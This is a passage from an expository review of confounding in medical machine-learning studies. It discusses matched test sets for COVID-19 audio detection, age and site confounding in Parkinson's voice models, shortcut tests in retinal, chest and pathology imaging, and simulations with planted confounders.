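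An AUC of 0.62 is low, but with 907 pairs it is clearly above 0.5. The model was detecting a difference between cases and controls with the same recorded symptoms. That difference could have been a real effect of the virus on the voice, or residual confounding.

Some confounding could have remained after matching, for several reasons. The researchers did not match on fever, fatigue or headache, and the metadata-only baseline's AUC of 0.59 on matched pairs shows that the unmatched variables still carried information about infection. The survey did not offer "sore throat" and "runny or blocked nose" as answers until the summer of 2021, so earlier volunteers could not report them. Test and Trace did not begin inviting a random sample of its users, whatever their result, until November 2021, so the controls from that channel may have made their recordings later in the year than the cases.

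Everyone in the later matched test set joined after the survey had added the two symptoms and the invitations had changed. The AUC was again 0.62, so neither problem can account for much of it.

Many volunteers knew their test result when they made the recording, which is a harder problem. Budd and colleagues warn that knowing the result could affect their emotions, their behaviour and where they chose to record. Matching cannot remove such a difference, because the cases knew they were positive and the controls knew they were negative. The study also did not record what device or microphone people used.

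Coppock and colleagues made two attempts to find out what the model was detecting. One used a deliberately weak classifier:

1. Describe each recording by 6,373 standard acoustic measurements, and condense these into a few principal components, calculated from the controls only.
2. Train a simple classifier to detect COVID-19 from those components.
3. Remove everyone it classifies correctly from the matched test set.
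4. Repeat with more components, then test the original model on the people who remain.

The researchers assumed that a classifier this crude could succeed only by using a confounder. They chose the number of components by testing it on an easier task, telling coughs from laughter, and stopped at 14, around the point where it became good at that. After they removed the people this classifier got right, the original model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases and on controls) fell from 0.59 to 0.51, about the same as guessing.

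This result is weaker than it looks, because a real sign of COVID-19 could produce the same fall in accuracy. Suppose COVID-19 causes an obvious voice change in a fifth of people, and both models classify those people correctly and guess for the rest. The original model's accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Removing everyone the weak classifier got right removes everyone with the obvious sign, and the original model's accuracy on the remaining people is 0.50. The laughter task makes this explanation less likely, but only if a sign of COVID-19 must be harder to hear than the difference between a cough and a laugh.

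The other attempt replaced each case's recording with the most similar recording from a control. This should remove any sound that occurs only in people with COVID-19, because no control's recording would contain it. The AUC of a simple audio model fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Coppock and colleagues interpret the remaining performance above chance (0.50) as a sign of unmeasured confounding, since every recording now came from an uninfected person.

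Another explanation is that COVID-19 may roughen the voice as a cold does. The nearest control would then often be someone with a cold, and a genuine effect of the disease would persist after the swap. The fall of 0.05 does not prove there is a real sign either, because the nearest control may differ from the case in background noise or unreported symptoms. Coppock and colleagues conclude that unmeasured confounders may explain some of the remaining performance, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

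They also trained a network that estimates its confidence in each prediction. On the random test set, it was 77% accurate overall and 93% accurate for the fifth of people with the highest-confidence predictions. On the matched test set, the confidence estimates were not useful for judging whether a prediction was correct. This suggests that the network had not learned a reliable sign of infection, but doesn't show what it had learned.

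### Whether it is fair to match on symptoms

One objection is that matching on symptoms is overmatching, because COVID-19 causes coughs and the matched test set therefore penalised the model for detecting what a doctor would listen for.

The objection is partly right, because some of the fall from 0.80 to 0.62 came from losing a real, not spurious, association between COVID-19 and its symptoms.

Coppock and colleagues matched on symptoms anyway because they wanted the model to detect a sound that COVID-19 causes, that people cannot notice for themselves, and that is common in cases and rare in controls. People already know whether they have a cough, and asking them is simpler than inferring it from a recording. For this purpose, a symptom that people can report is a confounder even when the disease causes it.

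Their answer is convincing for an app that people choose to use, since the same app could ask about symptoms. It is less convincing for passive monitoring, where nobody can ask, and for people with a reason to give wrong information. Coppock and colleagues accept both exceptions. A traveller who wants to board a plane might deny having a cough that a microphone could still pick up.

The matching was also less severe than the objection implies, because it balanced the groups on whether people had a cough, not on how the cough sounded. If COVID-19 produced a distinctive cough, as some of the early papers suggested, a model could still have used it to distinguish infected from uninfected people who had a cough. But on the recordings of three coughs, the matched AUC was only 0.58.

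### Audio compared with a questionnaire

An audio test could still be useful if it added information beyond what people can report. To measure this, Coppock and colleagues drew a test set that resembled the general population. They set the share of people with symptoms to 65% among cases and 20% among controls, and balanced age and sex. They compared the audio model with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on symptoms and demographic data.

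| Information used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 | 0.717 to 0.748 |
| Symptoms and demographics | 0.757 | 0.743 to 0.771 |
| All of these | 0.787 | 0.772 to 0.801 |

The questionnaire did slightly better than the audio (p = 0.003). It would probably have done even better with all the available answers, because the random forest did not use fever or a changed sense of smell or taste, two of the main symptoms for which people were told to get tested.

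Adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03 (p < 0.001). This seems at odds with the paper's title, which says that audio showed no evidence of improving on simple symptom checkers. But some of the gain may not come from information about the disease. The researchers balanced symptoms, age and sex in this test set, but they do not mention balancing recruitment channel, so the audio may still have contained clues to how people were recruited. It may also have supplied details that a fuller questionnaire would have covered.

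An even simpler comparison uses a single question, whether someone has any symptoms. Coppock and colleagues give its AUC for three mixes of people, which can be set beside the audio model's results:

| People compared | AUC, any symptoms | AUC, audio |
|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the first two rows, the audio neural network did no better than one yes-or-no question. Equal AUCs do not prove that the network used the same information as the question, but its AUC fell when the link between symptoms and infection weakened.

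The questionnaire outperformed audio by a wider margin in COVID-19 Sounds, a dataset that another team collected through an app. In a general population simulated from this dataset, symptoms gave an AUC of 0.79 and audio gave 0.68. The intervals were wide (0.71 to 0.87 and 0.59 to 0.77) because the test set had only about 200 people.

The AUC weighs all thresholds together, whereas a health service has to choose one and live with its errors. Coppock and colleagues therefore also estimated each model's expected utility, counted in infections prevented per person tested. Let π be the share of people infected and R the number of people an infected person would go on to infect. Let ε be the harm of isolating one person, expressed as an equivalent number of infections. If isolation always works and a false negative causes no extra infections, their formula reduces to

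expected utility = π × sensitivity × (R − ε) − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × ε.

The single question about symptoms has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80 in the general population. With π = 0.02, R = 1 and ε = 0.02, it prevents the equivalent of about 9 infections per 1,000 people tested. If isolation is ten times as harmful (ε = 0.2), it causes a net loss of about 29 per 1,000, because roughly 15 uninfected people isolate for every infected one. A stricter threshold or no test at all would then be better.

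Coppock and colleagues picked the best threshold for each model under several values of π, R and ε. Adding audio to the questionnaire increased the utility in some of these settings and reduced it in others. Utility can fall despite the higher AUC because a ROC curve with more area under it can still be lower at the chosen threshold. Every model also became less useful as they increased the share of controls with symptoms from 10% to 30%, so an audio test would have been least helpful in a bad season for colds and flu.

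### Newer models on the same recordings

Other researchers can download an open edition of the recordings, the UK Health Security Agency's *The UK COVID-19 Vocal Audio Dataset*. To protect privacy, it leaves out the recordings of the spoken sentence and gives less detailed metadata. The study's main results came from those sentence recordings, so anyone who wants to reproduce the results must apply to the agency for the full dataset.

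Papers have continued to report high scores on unmatched test sets. In *RespiraMFM*, Siam, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model both the recording and a written description of the person's symptoms, and reported an AUC of 0.910 on 11,121 people from the UK dataset. The test set of held-out groups has the same number of people, and Pigoli and colleagues' logistic regression had reached 0.89 on it without any audio. The two models differ in too many ways for the 0.02 gap to measure what the recordings added, but most of the 0.910 was clearly attainable without them.

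He and colleagues used the matched test set to evaluate three newer audio networks, two of them built for health sounds. They left the networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the networks' output. The AUCs were 0.538, 0.542 and 0.577. Retraining the networks might have raised these figures, but the results provide no evidence that better general-purpose audio models have found a strong sign of COVID-19.

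In their main experiment, He and colleagues tested a popular way of improving such models, training them to link each recording to its speaker's symptoms, age and sex. For comparison, they trained the same system on profiles swapped between people of the same sex and infection status. Training on the correct profiles made the system better at matching recordings to profiles, but changed the AUC on the matched test set by only −0.0003, 0.0009 and 0.013 for the three networks, and all three intervals included zero. They then repeated the experiment on one tuberculosis dataset and two other COVID-19 datasets, with 200 matched people in each, and again found no consistent improvement in detecting the disease.

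## Audits of existing datasets and of published studies

The COVID-19 researchers planned their matched test sets in advance. Most medical datasets weren't designed for matching, but researchers can still match cases and controls afterwards if enough of them resemble one another. One such audit examined a model that detects Parkinson's disease from the voice. The model's AUC fell after matching but stayed above chance.

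### Parkinson's disease in voice recordings

Parkinson's disease impairs control of movement, including the movements of speech, so a voice recording might reveal it. Age also changes the voice, making it noisier and less steady. Purkayastha tried to separate the two effects in the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection of recordings from 833 people at five American and Canadian sites. The 106 people with Parkinson's had a mean age of 72, and the 147 controls had a mean age of 45.

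The voice model was an audio spectrogram transformer, a network with 86 million parameters that processes a recording as an image of its frequencies over time. Purkayastha scored each person with a version of the model trained on other people. The model's AUC was 0.843, compared with 0.875 for a confounder-only baseline using age alone, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The network might therefore have been doing no more than estimating people's ages.

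Purkayastha then compared people of similar ages:

| People compared | Cases | Controls | Age gap in years | AUC, voice | AUC, age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 106 | 147 | 27.5 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Aged 55 to 85 | 102 | 49 | 4.1 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 84 | 45 | 1.4 | 0.787 | 0.568 |

Restricting the comparison to ages 60 to 80 removed 102 of the 147 controls but only 22 of the 106 cases, so it had much the same effect as choosing older controls. Age alone then separated cases from controls little better than chance, and a model that only estimated age would have done no better. The voice model still had an AUC of 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.695 to 0.863).

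The pair decomposition gives a rough idea of how much the age gap raised the AUC. Pairs in which both people were aged 60 to 80 made up 24% of all pairs. The AUC was 0.787 in those pairs and 0.843 overall, so it must have been about 0.86 in the rest, most of which paired an older case with a younger control. Purkayastha attributes the whole drop of 0.056 to age confounding. Some of it may instead come from controls that are harder to tell from cases, as in the example of scarred lungs, if the voices of healthy older people sound more like those of people with Parkinson's.

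Training a new model on only the 129 people aged 60 to 80 gave an AUC of 0.798. Purkayastha treats this as independent support because the new model was not trained on data with the wide age gap. The estimate is imprecise, with AUCs ranging from 0.667 to 0.889 across the five held-out groups. The analysis also does not address a second confounder, the country where people were recorded.

### Cases without local controls

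The 62 Canadians with Parkinson's had no Canadian controls, and the dementia comparison has the same gap because it shares the American control group. A model that recognised only that a recording was Canadian, perhaps from the microphone or the room, would rank 62 of the 106 Parkinson's cases above every control and tie on the other 44, for an AUC of

62/106 + ½ × 44/106 = 0.79.

Restricting the ages barely changes this. Of the 84 cases aged 60 to 80, 45 were Canadian, and the same calculation gives 0.77. That is close to the voice model's 0.787, so the age-restricted result is weak evidence that the model detects a sign of Parkinson's. The retrained model's 0.798 is no stronger evidence, because its training data had no Canadian controls either.

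Purkayastha therefore removed the Canadians. Among the 39 American cases and 45 American controls aged 60 to 80, the AUC was 0.726. The two AUCs imply that Canadian cases scored higher than the controls in about 84% of pairs, compared with 73% for American cases. The model would produce such a gap if it partly recognised the recording site, or if the Canadians had more advanced disease. The dataset includes a measure of severity, but Purkayastha did not use it.

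On the 28 pairs of Americans matched on age and sex, the voice model's AUC was 0.760 (0.628 to 0.877), while age alone was at chance, at 0.504 (p = 0.02 for the difference). The rise from 0.726 to 0.760 means little in groups this small. Purkayastha considers 0.726 the least confounded estimate, though not an unconfounded one. The dataset doesn't identify which of the four American sites recorded each person, and training was stopped at a point that favoured performance on the people later used for testing. Even so, the model can probably still detect Parkinson's to some extent once country, age and sex are controlled for.

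The dementia results follow a similar pattern but are harder to interpret, because 70 of the 73 people with dementia were Canadian. Recognising the country would by itself give an AUC of 0.98. The voice model had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.905 for age alone. Between ages 60 and 80, the figures were 0.809 and 0.598. The model may have detected dementia, the Canadian site or some of each. Only two Americans with dementia were aged 60 to 80, too few for matching or any other adjustment. Purkayastha writes that the model, with its AUC of 0.809, effectively functions as a country classifier. The data don't support a claim that strong, since a perfect country classifier would have done much better.

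Purkayastha also found a possible confounder in the choice of speaking tasks. The main analysis used eight, such as holding a vowel and retelling a story. With all the available tasks, the AUC rose to 0.942, probably because the tasks that people completed or skipped indicated their age or condition. Matching on age and sex would not fully remove this cue.

### Eye and chest images in which disease resembles ageing

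Some diseases change the body in the same way as ageing. Glaucoma, for instance, changes the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, as does ageing. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) developed a matched test to distinguish a model's use of age from its use of signs that age and disease share.

The test applies to foundation models, which are networks trained on large collections of images for general use. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a simple classifier predicts a disease from them. Age corresponds roughly to a direction in feature space, which Sharma found by subtracting the average features of people under 60 from those of people aged 60 or over. Sex also has a direction. A common audit, concept erasure, removes both directions from every image's features, retrains the classifier and records how much the AUC drops.

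The loss has two possible explanations. With a "shortcut", the classifier used age because age predicted the disease in that dataset. With an "overlap", the disease itself makes an image look older, so erasing age also erases part of the disease. Matching distinguishes them because age cannot help a classifier when cases and controls are equally old. Sharma's procedure has four steps:

1. Pair each case with a control of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
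2. Train the classifier on these pairs alone, with and without the age and sex directions, and record the loss in AUC.
3. Repeat the erasure after randomly reassigning ages and sexes among the patients, and subtract the average loss. This removes the cost of erasing any two directions, whatever they represent.
4. Repeat everything with 20 different random matchings.

If a loss remains, it suggests an overlap. If nothing remains, the original loss was probably due to a shortcut.

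Sharma applied the test to six models and four diagnostic tasks, with three models per task. Two tasks involved glaucoma, in the retinal datasets PAPILA (420 eyes) and ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes). The others involved an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) on chest X-rays. Erasure reduced the AUC in all 12 combinations, by between 0.008 and 0.090. To see what each part of the test contributed, Sharma added them one at a time:

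| Version of the test | Combinations with a loss | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure on all patients | 12 of 12 | |
| With age-matched pairs | 6 of 12 | Cleared all three models on PAPILA, two on ODIR-5K and one for pleural effusion |
| With reassigned ages and sexes | 2 of 12 | Cleared the other two for effusion, one on ODIR-5K and one for enlarged heart |
| With 20 matchings instead of one | 4 of 12 | Restored the last two of these, whose losses were small but consistent |
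| With matching on sex as well | 0 of 12 | Cleared the remaining four |

An audit that stopped at the fourth row would have concluded that ageing and disease overlap in four models. Those losses disappeared once the pairs were also matched on sex, so Sharma attributes them to sex. The randomly reassigned ages serve as a control because erasure can cause a loss by itself. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, removing age and sex from the matched patients caused a loss of 0.023, while removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes caused a loss of 0.024.

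The classifiers still detected glaucoma in the 79 age-matched pairs from PAPILA, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.80, while age and sex alone predicted it no better than chance. As with Parkinson's, the confounder had inflated the AUC but did not account for all of it.

Sharma concludes that each of the 12 losses is best explained as a shortcut. How convincing this is depends on whether the test could have detected an overlap between the disease and ageing. To check, Sharma created one by shifting the features of diseased patients a quarter of a standard deviation in the "older" direction. In one chest X-ray model, this increased the loss from erasure among all patients by 0.025 and the remaining loss in the matched test by 0.010. In a retinal model on ODIR-5K, it increased the first by 0.059 but the second by only 0.005, because the retrained classifier recovered most of the erased information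 from other features.

The test also gives false alarms of up to 0.005, so it can't reliably detect anything smaller. If the whole loss of 0.022 for that retinal model were due to an overlap, a proportional calculation suggests that only about 0.002 would show up after matching. The same calculation for the chest X-ray model gives about 0.009, which the test should detect. The conclusion that a model relies on a shortcut is therefore better supported for enlarged heart than for glaucoma on ODIR-5K. PAPILA provides separate evidence, because 0.051 of one model's 0.057 loss came from comparisons between people in different age bands, where a shortcut would help most.

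Sharma also ran the simpler check, subtracting the AUC on age-matched eyes from the AUC on all eyes. Further training of a retinal model on PAPILA, repeated three times, barely changed the AUC on all eyes, which stayed at about 0.83. But the drop after matching grew from 0.04 to about 0.10, and the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to nearly 0.50. The model had come to depend more on age, which could not be seen from the AUC on all eyes. On the larger ODIR-5K, where age is only weakly associated with glaucoma, the same kind of training raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the drop after matching stayed at about 0.01.

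An ophthalmologist then looked at 20 healthy PAPILA eyes without knowing their glaucoma scores or the patients' ages. The patients whose eyes made up the ten highest scores were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest. Yet the two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios, a measure of the hollow in the optic disc that glaucoma enlarges. The older group's eyes therefore scored higher without looking more glaucomatous on this measure. Such evidence could help distinguish a model that relies on age from one that scores older healthy eyes higher because they look more like eyes with glaucoma. With ten eyes in each group, though, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

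### Seventeen diagnoses in the UK Biobank

In *Opaque ontology*, Easley, Luo and colleagues (2025) matched cases and controls for 17 groups of mental and neurological diagnoses. They used brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers whose health records are linked to their scans. Each of the 5,861 cases had its own control, chosen from 31,225 people without any such diagnosis.

They matched on sex, then age, then head motion during the scan. Motion blurs the image, so if patients move more than healthy people, a classifier can identify them by the blur. Matching on motion is partly overmatching, because some neurological diseases cause movement. The brain measurements could still show any effects of the disease that don't depend on movement.

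The classifiers used measurements such as the volumes of brain regions, and later also patterns of brain activity and answers about people's background and lifestyle. Their average accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.69, where 0.50 is guessing. Easley and colleagues could reliably distinguish only two of the 17 groups from their controls, people with demyelinating diseases (such as multiple sclerosis) and people with depression. Brain volumes predicted demyelinating diseases with an accuracy of 0.68. Background and lifestyle data predicted depression better than any brain measurement did, with an accuracy of 0.58.

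To show that the scans and methods could give better results on an easier task, the researchers used them to tell people aged 67 to 70 from people aged 40 to 42. Accuracy was 0.90 with about 250 people and 0.94 with about 2,700. An unmatched study whose patients were much older than its controls could therefore reach high accuracy without detecting any disease.

Easley and colleagues matched everybody from the start and had no random test set for comparison, so their study does not show that this has happened elsewhere. They mainly blame the diagnostic codes, which a program had assigned from hospital and general practice records, often imprecisely. The brain measurements may also have been too crude.

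Their standard for success was unusually strict as well. They compared the average accuracy with its standard deviation across 100 random splits, not with the much smaller standard error. For the smallest group, each split tested 50 people, so chance alone would make the accuracy vary by about 0.07. An average of roughly 0.62 would then be needed to count as significant. Some of the 15 diagnoses may thus have left a faint trace in the scans. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.094 for demyelinating diseases but calls the result significant. A value near 0.01 would fit the size of the splits better, so this may be a misprint.)

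### Matching on hospital or scanner

Matching on age and sex does not control for differences between the machines that took the images. In *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019), a classifier trained on participants matched across two sites could tell the sites apart with an AUC of 0.99. On the paper's index of confounding, acquisition site scored higher than sex and about the same as an age difference of 11 years.

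Combining data from several sites distorts measured accuracy when people's characteristics also differ between the sites. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019) combined brain scans from two British studies, Cam-CAN and the UK Biobank. The measured accuracy was too high when the sex ratio differed between the two studies. When the data were matched by age and sex, it was similar to the accuracy within a single study.

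Digital pathology has the same problem, because hospitals differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive that many developers use, holds slides from more than 140 institutions. In *Biased data, biased AI*, a classifier identified the contributing institution with 70% accuracy using features from a network trained only on images of everyday objects. Accuracy rose to more than 86% with features from a network of the same design trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA. This may be because the institutions contributed different cancers, so recognising the institution helped the network predict the cancer type, but training on any tissue images might have had the same effect.

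Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*, 2026) tested what happens when a slide's hospital predicts its diagnosis in training but not in testing. They took slides from two hospitals in each of four cancer datasets and kept the test slides balanced so that hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. They strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides without changing the number of training slides.

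They measured the link between class and hospital with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, where both classes have the same mix of hospitals, to 1, where each class comes from its own hospital. If there are two hospitals with equal numbers of slides, and equal numbers of cases and controls, V is the share of cases from one hospital minus the share of controls from it. In the earlier two-scanner example, V is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

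As V rose, accuracy on the balanced test slides fell for most combinations of model and dataset. The test slides stayed the same, so harder controls can't explain the fall, as they might in an audit of a finished model. The experiment shows how easily a classifier learns to use the hospital as a cue, but not how strongly hospital and label were linked in the data behind any published model.

The six foundation models differed greatly in balanced accuracy, which Carretero and colleagues averaged over all values of V. With the same classifier on top, CONCH averaged 85% across the four datasets and Kaiko averaged 67%. Kaiko's features also carried the strongest trace of the hospital. However, a low average can mean either that a model relied on the hospital or that it was poor at the task from the start. A third model, KEEP, averaged 86% on the breast cancer slides but only 55% on the lymph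 node slides, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies. The accuracy at V = 0 would help, since the hospital is of no use there.

The researchers also tried ComBat, a standard correction that estimates each hospital's effect on the features and subtracts it. Average accuracy fell in 34 of 48 combinations and rose in 14. Correcting for hospital differences therefore does not replace checking whether the model still relies on them.

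Confounders in pathology can also come from outside the laboratory, such as the amount of tissue on a slide. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) describes a model that predicts HER2 status, which guides breast cancer treatment, from ordinary stained slides. In its TCGA training data, the positive slides tended to have more tissue. Training on negatives matched to the positives by tissue area lowered the AUC on slides from Yale from 0.85 to 0.81, and the researchers attribute this drop of about 0.04 to tissue size. Tissue size evidently helped predict HER2 status at Yale too, so a good result at a second hospital did not rule out confounding.

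Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, examined models for several cancers. Molecular markers tend to occur together, and with clinical features such as tumour grade, which pathologists judge from the same slide. The models' accuracy in predicting one marker varied substantially with the status of the others. For several markers, the models added only modestly to what a pathologist could already infer from grade and similar features.

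### How often researchers make the check

Purkayastha surveyed 13 published studies of Parkinson's detection from the voice. Seven gave the age distributions of both cases and controls. None tested a baseline that used only demographic data, and none deliberately repeated its evaluation in a narrower age range. The survey covered studies chosen as representative, not every study in the field, so the proportions are rough.

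In one of the 13, by Rahman and colleagues, the cases were on average eight years older than the controls. The researchers excluded people under 50 but did not test how well age alone could distinguish cases from controls. If ages in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, age alone would have an AUC of about 0.71, compared with the study's reported AUC of 0.753.

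Lack of expertise is probably not the main obstacle. The Bridge2AI audit grew out of a summer school exercise where people with no experience in voice research noticed the age gap within hours.

A confounder-only baseline can also reveal confounding in image datasets. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) predicted pneumonia in a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays from properties of the image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings, without using any pixel values. Balanced accuracy was 0.992 within the training images but 0.496 on the dataset's official test images, because the link between file properties and diagnosis no longer held there.

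The official test images therefore give some of the protection of a matched test set, though nobody appears to have designed them to do so. Pretrained models that analysed the X-rays themselves still had AUCs of 0.89 to 0.97 on these images, and the same file properties could not explain those results. But some published studies merge the official training and test images and split them again at random, which puts the file cue back into the test set. A model that detects traces of that cue in the pixels can then use them to score higher.

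Some developers consider acquisition variables in advance. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for an AI system that grades prostate biopsies, identifies the slide scanner as an important confounder. Its patient groups differ in both cancer grade and scanner, so the two are associated, and the protocol warns that results will be too optimistic if the validation slides share this association.

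### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models. According to Vangala and colleagues, researchers following it should describe the evaluation data, how well the model separates the groups, how accurate its probabilities are, the thresholds and the statistical uncertainty. Purkayastha writes that the guideline also recommends assessing demographic factors, and that voice researchers have largely not done so.

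Good reporting helps readers spot a possible confounder, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on that confounder. A paper could state that the cases were 27 years older than the controls and give an AUC with its confidence interval, without showing how much of the AUC was due to age. Purkayastha proposes that every voice study report the ages of cases and controls, the AUC of a demographic-only baseline on the same data splits, and the model's AUC within a restricted age range.

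These additions would have exposed the age gap in Bridge2AI but not the missing Canadian controls, because the proposed baseline uses only demographic data. Adding country, site and recording device would make the rule more useful. If curators withhold these variables to protect privacy, they could calculate the baseline themselves and publish its AUC.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has put the final version of its guidance on AI-enabled device software on its B-list of planned documents. *AI as health care*, an account of the guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the FDA expects developers to address bias early and validate their products "across representative populations".

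A representative sample preserves any link between scanner and disease in the clinic, so a model that recognises the scanner can still score well on it. A regulator could also ask for the AUC within each scanner, department and age group to detect the confounding. Developers can calculate these AUCs from the same sample if each group contains enough cases and controls.

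## Experiments with confounders planted by the researchers

Nobody knows for certain which features a trained model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a matched test set has given the right result. Researchers who create the confounding themselves know in advance what the test should detect. They can make a disease common at one hospital and rare at another, or add an artificial mark to most of the diseased images, and then see whether the test detects the confounding.

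### Pneumonia made common at one hospital and rare at another

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the preprint of the pneumonia study described earlier, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify the hospital system where a chest X-ray was taken. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the side of the body strongly indicated the hospital system, but the network did not need them. In a sample of 100 NIH images, it could identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty from any one of most of the 49 regions of an image.

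The hospital was a useful cue because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. These figures imply that about three quarters of the case-control pairs had one image from each hospital, and that the network ranked the case higher in roughly 98% of those pairs.

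Zech and colleagues then varied the confounding deliberately by changing the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new images with the same imbalance, then on images from Indiana. The values in the column for hospital alone can be calculated from the two hospitals' rates.

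| Pneumonia, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia, NIH | AUC, hospital alone | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external AUCs were almost the same. Every imbalance raised the internal AUC, by 0.07 to 0.16, and in all four imbalanced groups the network did significantly worse on images from Indiana than on images from its training hospitals.

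The rise in AUC is about what the pair decomposition predicts. Suppose a network detects pneumonia within each hospital as well as the balanced one did (AUC 0.74), but also ranks every image from the high-rate hospital above every image from the other. With pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, its AUC would be about 0.87, midway between the two observed values of 0.899 and 0.849. On a test set matched by hospital, with equal numbers from each, its AUC would drop to 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.25 = 0.62. Zech and colleagues did not build such a test set, so their experiment demonstrates the problem but does not test matching as a remedy.

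These experiments offer weaker evidence that confounded training made the networks worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% interval there was 0.55 to 0.73 for the network with the highest internal AUC and 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced one, and the researchers did not test the difference between them. But all four confounded networks scored below the balanced one in Indiana, as one would expect if they had learned less about the lungs.

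### Simulations with known answers

Chyzhyk and colleagues simulated the data themselves, so they knew exactly what each signal contained. They selected balanced test sets with the confound-isolating method described earlier. The outcome y was a number, not a diagnosis, and x stood for the brain signal. With x₀ and z₀ as random noise, the three simulations were:

1. z = y + z₀ and x = x₀ + z. The signal contains y only by way of the confounder z.
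2. z = y + z₀ and x = x₀ + y + z. The signal contains y directly as well.
3. z = ½y + z₀ and x = x₀ + y + z₀. The direct link remains, but the confounder is weaker.

Once the confounder is controlled for, prediction should therefore fail in the first simulation and succeed in the other two. The researchers compared the balanced test sets with two common alternatives. One uses all the data at once to subtract from the signal whatever the confounder can predict. The other is a baseline that predicts from the confounder alone.

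| Simulation | Right answer | Balanced test set | Subtraction from all data | Confounder-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No direct link | Correct | Correct | Predicts y |
| 2 | Direct link | Correct | Misses the link | Predicts y |
| 3 | Direct link | Correct | Misses the link | Predicts y poorly |

The baseline could not have distinguished the first two simulations, because y and z are the same in both and only x differs. It measures how much the confounder could help, but does not measure what else is in the signal. Subtraction failed because it removed genuine information about y along with the confounder. A version that uses only the training data to estimate what to subtract gave acceptable answers in all three simulations.

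These conditions were favourable for a balanced test set because there was only one confounder, which the researchers knew and had measured without error.

### Fluid intelligence, age and income

Chyzhyk and colleagues then used real brain scans, where the right answer is unknown. They predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with age as the confounder because this ability declines with age. They also predicted age, with head motion as the confounder because older people move more in the scanner. The table gives the average error, followed in brackets by the chance-level error, measured after shuffling the outcomes.

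| Outcome | Confounder | Random test sets | Balanced test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, Cam-CAN (points) | Age | 4.10 (6.05) | 4.31 (4.60) |
| Age, Cam-CAN (years) | Head motion | 6.17 (16.00) | 6.49 (15.21) |
| Age, UK Biobank (years) | Head motion | 4.82 (6.95) | 5.08 (7.26) |

The model that predicted fluid intelligence beat chance by 1.95 points on random test sets but by only 0.29 points on balanced ones, and the smaller margin was not significant (p = 0.06). Age alone predicted the scores slightly better than the brain scans did, with an error of 4.03. Predictions of age from the scans remained far better than chance after balancing for motion, so the scans contained information about age that didn't come from motion.

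The model's error for fluid intelligence hardly changed, but the error of guessing did, presumably because the people in the balanced test sets had more similar scores. Anyone who compared only the model's two errors, 4.10 and 4.31, would have concluded that age did not matter. The AUC avoids this problem because guessing always gives 0.5. The balanced test sets also had only about 120 people each, so a weak direct link between the scans and fluid intelligence could have gone undetected.

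In a fourth example, the balanced test sets may have wrongly indicated confounding. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted the income of 8,556 people from their social circumstances and mental health, with educational qualifications as the confounder. Prediction fell to chance on the balanced test sets, whereas subtracting the effect of qualifications slightly improved it. They think that qualifications, social circumstances and mental health probably all contribute. The error varied about nine times as much on the balanced test sets as on random ones, so the apparent absence of a link is weak evidence that none exists.

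### When discarding people raises accuracy

Balancing a sample usually means discarding people, and that can distort the result. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted sex from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, with brain size as the confounder. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone predicted sex with an F1 score of about 0.8. (F1 combines precision with sensitivity, and guessing would score 0.5 here.)

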